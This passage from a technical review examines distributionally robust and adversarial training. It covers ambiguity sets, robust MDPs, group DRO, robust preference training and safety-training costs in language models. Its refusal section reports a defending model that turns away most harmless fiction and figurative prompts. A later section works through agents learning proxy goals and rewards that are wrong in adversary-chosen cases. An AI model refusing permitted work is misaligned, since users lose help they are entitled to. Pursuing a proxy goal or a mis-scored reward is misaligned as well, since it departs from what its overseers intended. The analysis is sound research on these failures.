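The advantage of total variation and the mixture grows as the dangerous environments become rarer. If these environments have a nominal probability of 0.00001, the lowest positive share in the maze experiments, raising it to 10% takes a chi-squared distance of about 1,000 or a ratio cap of 10,000. The KL radius needed rises only to 0.83, but a radius that large can raise the share of right-door mazes to 63%, and the price in the door task rises from zero to 0.40. The total variation and mixture sets stay about the same size, and their price stays at zero.

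Under both, the adversary may put its whole allowance on the single worst environment. If "worst" means lowest return and the generator sometimes produces sealed mazes, the entire 10% can go to those mazes, and the mouse gets no protection against the corner rule. Defining "worst" as highest regret avoids this.

### When training never contains the dangerous environments

Reweighting doesn't help if an environment's nominal probability is exactly zero. The KL and chi-squared formulas become infinite, and a ratio cap leaves the probability at zero. Total variation sets and mixtures, as defined above, also use only environments that already occur in the nominal mix. A designer could extend them to a longer list of environments, but a person or system would have to supply that list.

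With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can reach new environments because it moves existing ones instead of reweighting them. Suppose distance is the number of squares the cheese moves. If every maze starts with the cheese in the corner, an average distance of 1 lets the adversary move the cheese ten squares in 10% of mazes or one square in all of them. If unlocking the other door counts as a distance of 1, the adversary can instead change the doors in every maze, and the price is 0.40. If it counts as 100, the adversary can change them in only 1% of mazes, and the price is zero. The designer's definition of distance therefore determines the price, and there is seldom an obvious way to measure how far apart two environments are.

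Predefined groups avoid that question. The designer can put all mazes with the cheese away from the corner into one group and let the adversary raise its weight to 10%. The mix of doors inside each group stays the same, so no capability is lost in the door task. But the designer has to know that the cheese's position matters, and a main reason for using an adversary was to avoid having to guess this. The designer also needs at least a few examples from the group, or a generator that can make them.

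*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) uses a generative model to supply the new cases. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution the model can produce while still reconstructing the original data well enough. A training loop adjusts the model to make the task harder, with a penalty that increases when reconstruction gets too poor. The predictor then trains on the generated data.

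The limit on reconstruction error works because it also limits a KL divergence, with P and Q in the opposite order from before. This divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q), stays finite when an environment has zero probability under P. Raising an environment's probability from 0 to 10% takes a radius of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. In the door task, a set defined by this divergence alone would let the right-door mazes rise to 29%, so no capability would be lost.

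Wen and Yang trained a model to forecast electricity data, using California data from 2023 and 2024, then tested it on other years in California and on Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. Compared with ordinary training, their method lowered the average squared error by 64%, DRO with a KL set by 36%, and DRO with a relaxed Wasserstein set by 24%. Wen and Yang argue that such relaxed sets include many unrealistic distributions and make the result too conservative.

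Part of the improvement came from the generator alone, since adding generated data without an adversary lowered the error by 40%, which was already better than KL or Wasserstein DRO. The experiment also doesn't measure how much performance robust training loses on the nominal distribution, because no test set came from the region and years used for training. In the most similar test set, California in 2022, the error fell from 0.0183 to 0.0047, so there is no sign of a loss close to that distribution. The method's convergence guarantee assumes a smooth loss function, and its protection weakens if the generator can't represent the worst case that might occur.

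The method in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) needs only samples from the nominal model, so it also works with a proprietary model that developers can't inspect. The adversary is a second generator whose outputs must stay within a set distance of the nominal model's. That distance is estimated from samples using the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance. Compared with decisions based on the nominal model alone, the robust decisions had 60% lower regret in rare situations in an inventory problem and led to 50% fewer collisions in a navigation task. These comparisons don't isolate how much of the benefit came from restricting the adversary to a generator. The theory assumes bounded outcomes and a loss that can't change abruptly, and the search may find only a local worst case.

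Generative sets reduce conservatism by keeping the adversary close to realistic data, but this may be a problem when an agent can learn a proxy goal. If every maze in the training data has the cheese in the corner, a good generative model will probably learn to always put it there. It would then exclude both unrealistic mazes and the mazes that could reveal that the agent learned the wrong goal. ACCEL had a similar limit, since it needed edits that could move the cheese when the generator never did.

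### Sets fitted to the data and the decision

Many designers choose a set to guard against having too little data, without expecting the world to change. The confidence rule described earlier usually means drawing a ball around the observed frequencies. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, point out that this limits errors in every direction, including directions that barely affect the cost. Their method, CADRO, limits errors only where they would hurt:

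1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the ordinary best decision.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on that decision's average cost, with the chosen confidence.
4. Let the set contain every distribution under which the ordinary decision's average cost is within the bound.
5. Find the decision that does best under the worst distribution in this set.

With at least the chosen confidence, the final decision's true average cost is no higher than the method predicts. The prediction also approaches the true lowest cost as more data are collected. Schuurmans and Patrinos tested the method on choosing sites for three bicycle stalls near 50 places of interest, using 100 random data sets of each size. It gave tighter cost predictions than total variation, KL and Wasserstein balls at the same confidence level. Its decisions also had lower true costs, so in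 this example a better-shaped set reduced the loss of ordinary performance. The guarantee requires independent samples from the true distribution, a finite list of possible outcomes and a known cost for each.

Those conditions matter for proxy goals. In the simplest version of step 3, the margin added to the observed cost is:

√( ln(1/β) / 2m ) × (highest cost − lowest cost)

Here m is the number of data points in the second part and 1 − β is the confidence. With 230 mazes and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.10, so the set would include distributions where the corner-seeking mouse fails about 10% of the time. With 23,000 mazes, the margin shrinks to 0.01. Collecting more data from the training mix makes the designer more certain about that mix, but doesn't help predict whether the mix will change once people use the system. A set that shrinks as the data grows therefore gives less protection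 against such a change.

The same caution applies to the proof by Sutter and colleagues, described earlier, that DRO gives the lowest predicted loss for a chosen limit on overoptimistic predictions. For independent samples from a finite list of outcomes, the best method uses a relative-entropy (KL divergence) set around the observed frequencies. The divergence takes the observed distribution first, as in the generative sets. This method does at least as well as any Wasserstein or moment-based set that meets the same limit. Sutter and colleagues also note that a moment-based set, which limits only summary figures such as the mean and variance, can stay too large however much data there is, because distributions with very different shapes can share those figures.

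This result holds in the limit of unlimited data, and the best set has a different shape when the samples depend on one another, as in a Markov chain. The result also doesn't show that KL sets have the lowest price of robustness, because it ranks methods by predicted loss rather than ordinary performance. In the bicycle problem, with limited data and a fixed confidence level, the KL ball did worse than the cost-aware set.

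In *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets*, Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky (2025) discuss another way to fit a set to data, which is to build it from several smaller pieces so that it doesn't have to cover the gaps between them. This makes planning over time difficult, because three pieces per step over 24 steps give about 280 billion possible combinations, and older algorithms solve a separate problem for each one. Li and colleagues replace these separate problems with a single, larger one.

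### Adversaries that choose afresh at every step

Planning over time also creates a new kind of conservatism, which researchers study with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP describes a task as a collection of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to other states with certain transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the designer knows only a set that contains the true probabilities, and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst probabilities in that set.

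For a general ambiguity set, even finding the worst probabilities for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all large cases. Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular, which lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities for each part of the task separately. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes two versions. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every action in every state. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but the designer can link the actions available there, for example with a shared budget.

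In a small task from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Suppose p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the adversary can choose p separately for each action, it gives each a 0.4 chance of success, so the agent can't do better than 0.4. If both actions have to share the same p, the agent can toss a coin between them and succeed half the time, whatever p is. Ho and colleagues say that linking actions like this typically improves the resulting policy's performance. Their algorithms solve such problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, so the less conservative version need not take much more computation.

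Linking the actions within a state doesn't link one state to another. Suppose a task lasts 20 steps, each with its own state, and the reward is p on odd steps and 1 − p on even ones. Again p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but it is the same at every step, so the total is always 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10. A rectangular adversary can set p to 0.4 on the odd steps and 0.6 on the even ones, which makes the total 8. If the robust agent is offered a certain reward of 9 instead, it accepts and loses 1 whatever the true value of p, because it is guarding against a combination that can't occur. With 200 steps, the gap between the true total and the adversary's total grows from 2 to 20.

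How far this applies to AI training depends on when the adversary acts. In the maze experiments, the adversary picks a maze before the episode begins and can't change it afterward, so it can combine the worst parts of different mazes only if the generator could produce that combination. An adversary that pushes a robot at every step is much closer to the rectangular case. If the real disturbance is a steady wind, training against the worst push at each moment may make the robot needlessly cautious.

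Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study an adversary that must commit to one set of transition probabilities for the whole task. They give two reasons why the probabilities in different states are often linked. When a designer estimates all the probabilities from the same data, a single confidence region limits their combined error, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in others. Different transitions may also depend on the same hidden factors, as when a patient's genetic background affects many stages of a disease.

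An agent facing a committed adversary can learn which probabilities it is dealing with. Wang and Si prove that a policy has the best possible worst-case average reward if its total regret grows more slowly than time under every model in the set. The nominal model is in the set, so such a policy also reaches the best long-run average reward under that model, and the price of robustness is eventually zero. The proof that such policies exist assumes, roughly, that no mistake traps the agent for good, so the result doesn't help with irreversible damage. Wang and Si also construct a task without conditions of this kind, in which every policy keeps losing reward at a steady rate under some model.

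Learning also takes time, and the total loss from exploring typically keeps growing, for example with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si reduce this loss with a policy that starts by assuming the worst-case model, tests that assumption statistically as it acts, and switches to learning only when the observations contradict it. The total shortfall against the best worst-case average then stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts.

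Non-rectangular problems remain hard to solve. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that allow a general step-by-step solution without restricting the rewards. As a compromise, some sets link only certain states, and others describe all the transitions with a few shared factors. One compromise that Grand-Clément covers, "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", limits how many states can depart from their nominal probabilities, much like the budget in "The Price of Robustness".

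### Choosing among equally robust policies

Choosing more carefully among policies with the same worst case can recover some of the performance lost to a rectangular adversary, without changing the set. These policies may perform differently in milder conditions, and standard algorithms pick one arbitrarily. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) also requires the policy to be best-effort, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under all the probabilities in the set and strictly better under some.

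In their simplest example, the first action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is zero and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so every policy is equally robust. The second action is better whenever ξ is above zero, so always choosing it is the only best-effort policy.

Abate and colleagues prove that if the set is s-rectangular, at least one policy is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. To find one, their algorithm takes the policies with the highest worst-case return and keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns improve as conditions move away from the worst case.

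Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery grid where each move came in two versions. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a chance that was no higher and possibly lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the second version in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which version the researchers had listed first. The new algorithm chose it in every state, and on the largest grid, with 10,000 states, it raised the running time by only about a tenth. The researchers report how often the policy picked the better action but not how much return it gained, so it is unclear how much performance was recovered.

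Best-effort selection would fix one of the failures described earlier. When some mazes are sealed, a mouse that never moves is as robust as one that solves every solvable maze. The second mouse does better in some mazes and worse in none, so only it could be best-effort. Best-effort selection doesn't help in the 20-step task, because the certain reward of 9 is strictly better than the imagined worst case of 8, which leaves no tie to break. The agent still gives up the 10 it could have had.

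## What has worst-case training cost language models and other large networks?

Adversarial training has lowered the average accuracy of some large networks by several points. Others lost nothing, and some became better at ordinary tasks. In most of these experiments, the adversary was more limited than in the maze experiments, because it could only change how much each existing training example counted, not create new ones.

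### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the adversary change the weights of predefined groups. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Waterbirds usually appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one over land. A network can therefore classify most images correctly from the background alone.

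Group DRO puts more weight on the groups where the network's loss is highest. At first it did little on two of three datasets. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups, leaving no high-loss group to emphasize. The failures appeared only on new data. On CelebA, where the network judges whether a celebrity's hair is blond, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% both with and without group DRO.

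Group DRO worked much better once Sagawa and colleagues prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. The table compares the ordinary network that had the highest average accuracy with the group DRO network that had the highest worst-group accuracy. In MultiNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

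| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 95.8% | 37.8% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

By this comparison, the networks lost between 1.4 and 4.1 points of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues report a smaller drop of 1–3% because they compare group DRO with ordinary networks that also stopped training early. Early stopping alone lowered the ordinary network's average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 93.8%.

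On Waterbirds, group DRO could achieve most of its gain in worst-group accuracy with a smaller loss of average accuracy. With a strong penalty on large weights instead of early stopping, it reached 84.6% in the worst group and 96.6% on average, 0.7 points below the best ordinary network's average. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 1.4 points higher, but average accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

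Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that a designer who knows the groups may not need worst-case training. Before training, they cut every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 images in Waterbirds. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with this method, 80.5% with group DRO and 73.5% with ordinary training. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%.

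Ordinary training also did much better here than in the earlier study, reaching 85.5% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds. This is probably because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the training settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. Designers who have labelled examples of the rare group can therefore get some of the apparent benefit of an adversary by selecting among ordinarily trained networks in this way.

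Without such labels during training, a designer can still balance the classes, such as land birds and waterbirds. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) calls this surprisingly powerful. In tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, giving the classes equal weight raised average worst-group accuracy to 76.2%, about halfway between the results of ordinary training and group balancing.

Some networks can't improve on rare cases without getting worse on common ones. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO corrected about half of the rare cases in one version of the Squares dataset, but accuracy on the common cases fell.

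### Reweighting maths problems by difficulty

An adversary can also use groups that nobody has labelled. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped about 14,100 maths problems by how often the model being trained solved them. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes four answers to each problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. GRPO subtracts the average of the four rewards from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

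The adversary, Prompt-GDRO, changes the size of these updates:

1. The program checks whether at least one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, and averages this over recent attempts. The average estimates the problem's pass@8, the chance that eight attempts include a correct answer.
2. It sorts problems into bins by this estimate, from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A problem changes bins only when it crosses a boundary by some margin, so random noise doesn't keep moving it back and forth.
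3. For each bin b, it keeps a running score of the model's recent loss: new S(b) = (1 − β) × old S(b) + β × average loss in b.
4. It gives the bin a weight, w(b) = exp(η × S(b)), after limiting S(b) to a fixed range.
5. It multiplies the advantages of all answers in the bin by w(b), up to a maximum.

The setting η controls how strongly the adversary favours bins with high loss. If η × S(b) is 1 higher in one bin than in another, each problem in the first bin counts about 2.7 times as much. The score uses average loss so that a bin doesn't gain weight just by containing many problems.

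In an idealized version with fixed bins, where L(b) is the loss in bin b, this amounts to minimizing:

(1/η) × log [ sum over b of exp(η × L(b)) ]

This quantity is at least the loss in the worst bin, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of bins, divided by η. A high η therefore comes close to pure worst-case training, while a low η spreads the effort more evenly across the bins.

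The table shows pass@8 averaged over the test benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 4.9 | 9.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 | 9.0% |

Average single-answer accuracy also rose in every test at every size, though in one case only from 14.56% to 14.61%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by between 1.6 and 5.3 points. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, single-answer accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. These results showed no sign that the models lost ordinary capability in exchange for doing better on hard problems.

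### Why selecting hard problems can raise capability

With GRPO, a model learns nothing about correctness from a problem when all four answers are right or all four are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. As the model improves, more problems become too easy for it to learn from. Training that treats all problems alike does not focus on the ones the model can still learn from.

Prompt-GDRO shifted weight mainly towards problems with a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9. If attempts succeed independently, a single attempt at one of these problems succeeds about 11% to 25% of the time, and four attempts include both right and wrong answers about 37% to 68% of the time. These problems are hard, but the model solves them often enough to learn from them.

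GRPO also limits the damage from problems the model cannot solve. When the model never finds a correct answer to a problem, the advantages are zero, so giving that problem a larger weight has no effect. The adversary therefore cannot make unsolvable maths problems dominate the updates, unlike an adversary in the maze experiments, which could fill training with sealed mazes.

Panaganti and colleagues also tested Rollout-GDRO, which varies how many answers the model writes per problem while keeping the average at four. In theory, the best number of answers for a bin is proportional to the square root of the variance in its updates. The relative gains in pass@8 were 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%, close to those from Prompt-GDRO. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from focusing training where the model is still learning, and that protection against a worst case may contribute little.

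The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which can favour a method whose scores fluctuate more. Prompt-GDRO's weights also don't have to average 1, so they can change the overall learning rate as well as the balance between bins. A baseline with a retuned learning rate would show how much the learning rate effect matters.

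The experiment doesn't test proxy goals. Suppose a model learns a shortcut that gives the right answer to every training problem but fails elsewhere. Its pass@8 would be 1 on every training problem, so the adversary would not single out any of them as a weakness. If the training set contained a few problems where the shortcut failed every time, the adversary could give them extra weight, but their advantages would be zero, so the weight would have no effect. Prompt-GDRO could help against a shortcut only if the model sometimes solved the problems where the shortcut fails.

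### Robust preference training

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person or program has marked the better one. They may first train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

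Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an adversary reweight the pairs in each small batch of training data. A radius of 0.2 allows it to move 20% of the total weight. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 400,000 pairs and tested it on both familiar and shifted data. These are the scores for DPO:

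| Radius | Familiar data | Shifted: HHH Alignment | Shifted: MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

Performance on familiar data rose as a larger radius gave the adversary more freedom, even though robust training would be expected to lower it. Ordinary DPO evidently did not produce the best policy for that data. At the largest radius, the score on one of the shifted tests fell by almost 5 points, although it also varied much more between runs.

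Mandal and colleagues made proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, robust in the same way. Scores on familiar data hardly changed, with ordinary PPO at 59.8 and the robust versions between 59.6 and 60.3. On the shifted tests, the robust versions scored between 0.7 points below ordinary PPO and 1.7 points above it.

Reward models were much more sensitive. On RewardBench, a shifted test, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, then fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. At a radius of 1.0, the adversary can put almost all the weight on the pair with the highest loss in each batch, which may well be mislabelled. Results at the large radii varied widely between runs, and a separate single run on the reasoning questions showed no such large drop.

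Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) found a clearer trade-off in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that favoured text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to those in training, but got much worse as they shifted. Two robust versions, one using a KL set and the other a Wasserstein set, stayed stable.

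Xu and colleagues also trained larger Llama models and tested them on general benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the KL version scored 0.72 to 0.75 on following instructions, compared with 0.62 for ordinary DPO, and 0.22 to 0.24 on mathematics, compared with 0.03. But its score on a test of multi-step reasoning fell from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36, a loss that an average over the benchmarks would not show. Because the baseline is DPO, the gains may partly mean that robust training did less damage than DPO to abilities the model already had.

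Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, applied an adversary within each answer. Their method, DRTO, divides an answer into segments at words where the model was unsure and gives more weight to the segments with high loss. One version uses a KL set. The other uses a chi-squared set and minimizes:

average loss + √ρ × standard deviation of loss

This is the ordinary cost plus a penalty for fragility, as robust optimization theory predicts for small sets.

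Jin and colleagues trained a model on school-level maths problems from GSM8K and tested it on new problems from the same collection. The non-robust method scored 80.2%, and the robust versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a different maths collection. The chi-squared version beat the baseline in all five tests, raising accuracy on harder competition problems from 18.0% to 22.4%. The KL version beat the baseline in four tests and matched it in the fifth.

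The coding results were more mixed. With Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters, the KL version lost 2.4 points on one test and gained 9.6 and 2.7 on the other two. On the two tests that improved, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored about as well as the robust versions, so the baseline there was weak. Jin and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The ambiguity sets were also small. With a KL radius of 0.01, the adversary can raise the share of a rare kind of segment from 0.1% to only about 0.8%, and with a chi-squared radius of 0.1, to about 1.1%. The earlier maze example needed a KL radius of about 0.37. The small capability loss that Jin and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence of how much capability would be lost with strong protection against rare failures.

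Robust training might also need more data. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in their robust model's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training pairs, compared with the square root for ordinary DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) later proved a faster rate for the same robust methods, one that matches non-robust training in favourable conditions, so the earlier gap came at least partly from the proof rather than the methods. Both proofs assume much simpler models than the networks in the experiments.

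### Environments written by a language model

An adversary can also write new environments instead of only reweighting existing ones. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5.2 wrote both the environments, as Python programs, and the policies that had to solve them. In each round, the system proposed several harder environments, kept the one where the current policies did worst, and wrote a new policy for it. Built-in checks excluded infeasible environments.

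In COvolve, a policy written for the newest environment often did worse in earlier ones. The method therefore keeps all the policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode. It sets the probabilities to maximize the lowest average return across the stored environments. This maintained performance on old environments while the new ones became harder.

Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the policies in standard environments that the adversary had not written. In three mazes, both COvolve and a method that kept only the newest policy succeeded every time. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, COvolve succeeded in 71% of episodes and the newest policy in 62%, averaged over two runs. Choosing among all the policies with equal probability succeeded in only 13%, so keeping old policies helped only when the probability of using each one was well chosen.

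All three methods used environments from an adversary, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed mix of environments. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment without going through the easier ones first, which supports the idea that gradually increasing the difficulty helps. But the policies were programs and no network's weights changed, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training makes a language model itself less capable.

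Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models, task generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stops improving or declines. A developer who tests only on environments the adversary generates could miss this.

### Separating the adversary from the alignment tax

Safety training often uses adversaries that search for prompts that get a model to help with something harmful. The trained model may be less capable, but safety training without an adversary can also reduce capability. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it.

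Finding the adversary's share requires a third model, trained for safety on prompts that no adversary selected:

total loss = (original model − ordinary safety training) + (ordinary safety training − adversarial safety training)

Each term is a model's score on ordinary tasks. The first bracket is the alignment tax. The second is the additional drop in score caused by the adversary, and it can be negative.

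Models can lose capability even when they are trained without an adversary. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests: on example answers, on reasoning that justifies the decision, and on preferences. Across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, no method left general ability unimpaired while making refusals both hard to disable and easy to correct.

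Some of the lost capability may come from the training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or other models give a worse trade-off between safety and capability because they differ from what the model itself would write, and proposes rewriting them to match. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the loss depends on how developers train and test a model, and that they should measure it instead of assuming it is unavoidable.

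*AdvChain* (2025) reports what adversarial safety training did to two reasoning models. It trains them on chains of reasoning that include examples of correcting needless hesitation:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-7B, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.8% | 93.4% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.6% | 36.5% | 53.0% | 52.4% |

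The models lost up to 2 points on five of the six comparisons and gained 0.6 on the other. These figures combine both bracketed parts of the formula, so they don't show how much the adversarial examples contributed. The models refused far fewer harmless prompts than models with conventional safety training, which suggests that the adversarial method reduced the loss of capability on this measure.

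### Refusing harmless requests

*CHASE* (2026) trained a defending model against an attacker that used reinforcement learning to get better at disguising harmful requests. This gave broader protection than training on a fixed set of attacks. But on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, the defender complied with only 6 of the 25 harmless prompts containing figurative language. It complied with less than 30% of harmless prompts in some other categories, such as those presented as games or stories, and with more than 60% in factual categories.

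These refusals follow the pattern of the attacks, which often used fiction or role-play. Refusing stories makes sense if half of the stories in training hide a harmful request, but if only one in a thousand does in ordinary use, the model turns away 999 harmless users to stop one attack. The adversary makes attacks more common in training than in ordinary use, just as it changed the odds for the agents that could not see which environment they were in.

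*CHASE* presents this caution as a strength, because the refused categories are the ones attackers use most. The caution is reasonable for a system where one harmful answer would do great damage, but it is a severe loss of capability for a system that people use to write fiction.

A high refusal rate does not guarantee that a model is safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Models also differ in many other ways, so making a particular model safer could still make it refuse more harmless requests.

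*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) proposes training models to resolve ambiguous requests by considering a harmful interpretation without letting it decide the answer. If this works reliably, some of the excess caution comes from poor judgement that better training could correct without reducing protection.

### Which comparisons hold computation equal

An adversary that reweights existing data usually adds little work, because training already calculates the losses it needs. Several comparisons are therefore close to equal, but in different respects:

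| Comparison | Was computation equal? |
|---|---|
| Group DRO and ordinary training (Youbi Idrissi and colleagues) | Nearly: both took 39 minutes per pass through the data |
| Group DRO and balanced groups (Youbi Idrissi and colleagues) | No: a pass took 39 minutes with group DRO and 5 with balanced groups |
| Prompt-GDRO and GRPO (Panaganti and colleagues) | Intended to be: the number of answers per problem was the same |
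| Robust and ordinary DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Partly: the number of passes was matched, but the Wasserstein version needs extra calculations |
| DRTO and its non-robust baseline (Jin and colleagues) | No: DRTO took 16% to 17% longer |
| *AdvChain* and the original models | No: safety training came on top of the original training |

For Prompt-GDRO, the equality depends on how the program sorts the problems. It sorts them into bins using eight answers per problem, while GRPO trains on four. If the program generates extra answers only for sorting, they should count towards the adversary's computation.

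Choosing the adversary's strength can take far more compute than running the adversary. Mandal and colleagues tried six radii, which takes at least six training runs where ordinary training needs one. The best radius was 0.8 for one set of shifted data and 0.4 for the other, so a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't tell which radius is best.

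## What if the reward is wrong in the environments the adversary picks?

An adversary helps only if training rewards the right behaviour in the environments it picks. The maze experiments met this condition, but language models get their rewards from test programs, human ratings or other models. These rewards are probably least reliable in the unusual cases an adversary looks for.

### When high regret is a scoring error

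Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. In another 0.9% it is elsewhere and the program scores the mouse correctly. In the last 0.1% it is also elsewhere, but a bug still gives the reward in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the cheese pursues the true goal perfectly, but its measured regret is zero only in the mazes without the bug. In the mazes with the bug, it is about 1. A regret-seeking adversary therefore fills training with the mazes that have the bug, where the reward trains the mouse to go to the corner.

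If the mouse can see which mazes have the bug, it can learn a separate rule for them, and the main loss is training time. If it can't, it goes to the cheese with some probability p when the cheese is away from the corner. Its measured regret is 1 − p in the correctly scored mazes and p in the wrongly scored ones, so minimax regret sets p to 0.5. The mouse then misses the cheese half the time when the cheese is away from the corner, which is the failure the adversary was supposed to fix. Perfect ordinary training would send it to the cheese every time, because correct rewards outnumber wrong ones nine to one. The true average return on ordinary mazes falls only from 1 to 0.995, so a test on them would hardly reveal the damage.

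Scoring errors also take up a growing share of training as the agent improves. Suppose one maze in 1,000 has a scoring error and the agent really fails in one in 100. Scoring errors then account for about 9% of the mazes with high measured regret. Once the agent really fails in only one maze in 10,000, they account for about 91%.

The size of an error matters too. If a bug sometimes pays 10 at random in one maze out of 10,000, it adds at most 0.001 to the average return. But an adversary that compares the agent's best past return with its average return will see a large gap there that never closes. It may keep choosing that maze, much as it kept choosing the T-junctions. (In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the reward was right and only the estimate of regret was wrong.)

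People can catch some of these errors by inspecting the environments the adversary picks. Finding a bug that affects one maze in 1,000 would take a long search through random mazes, but a much shorter one through the adversary's picks if the adversary concentrates on the affected mazes. This works only if a person can recognize a wrong reward on sight, which is easier for a maze than for a long mathematical argument.

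### Letting the adversary choose the reward

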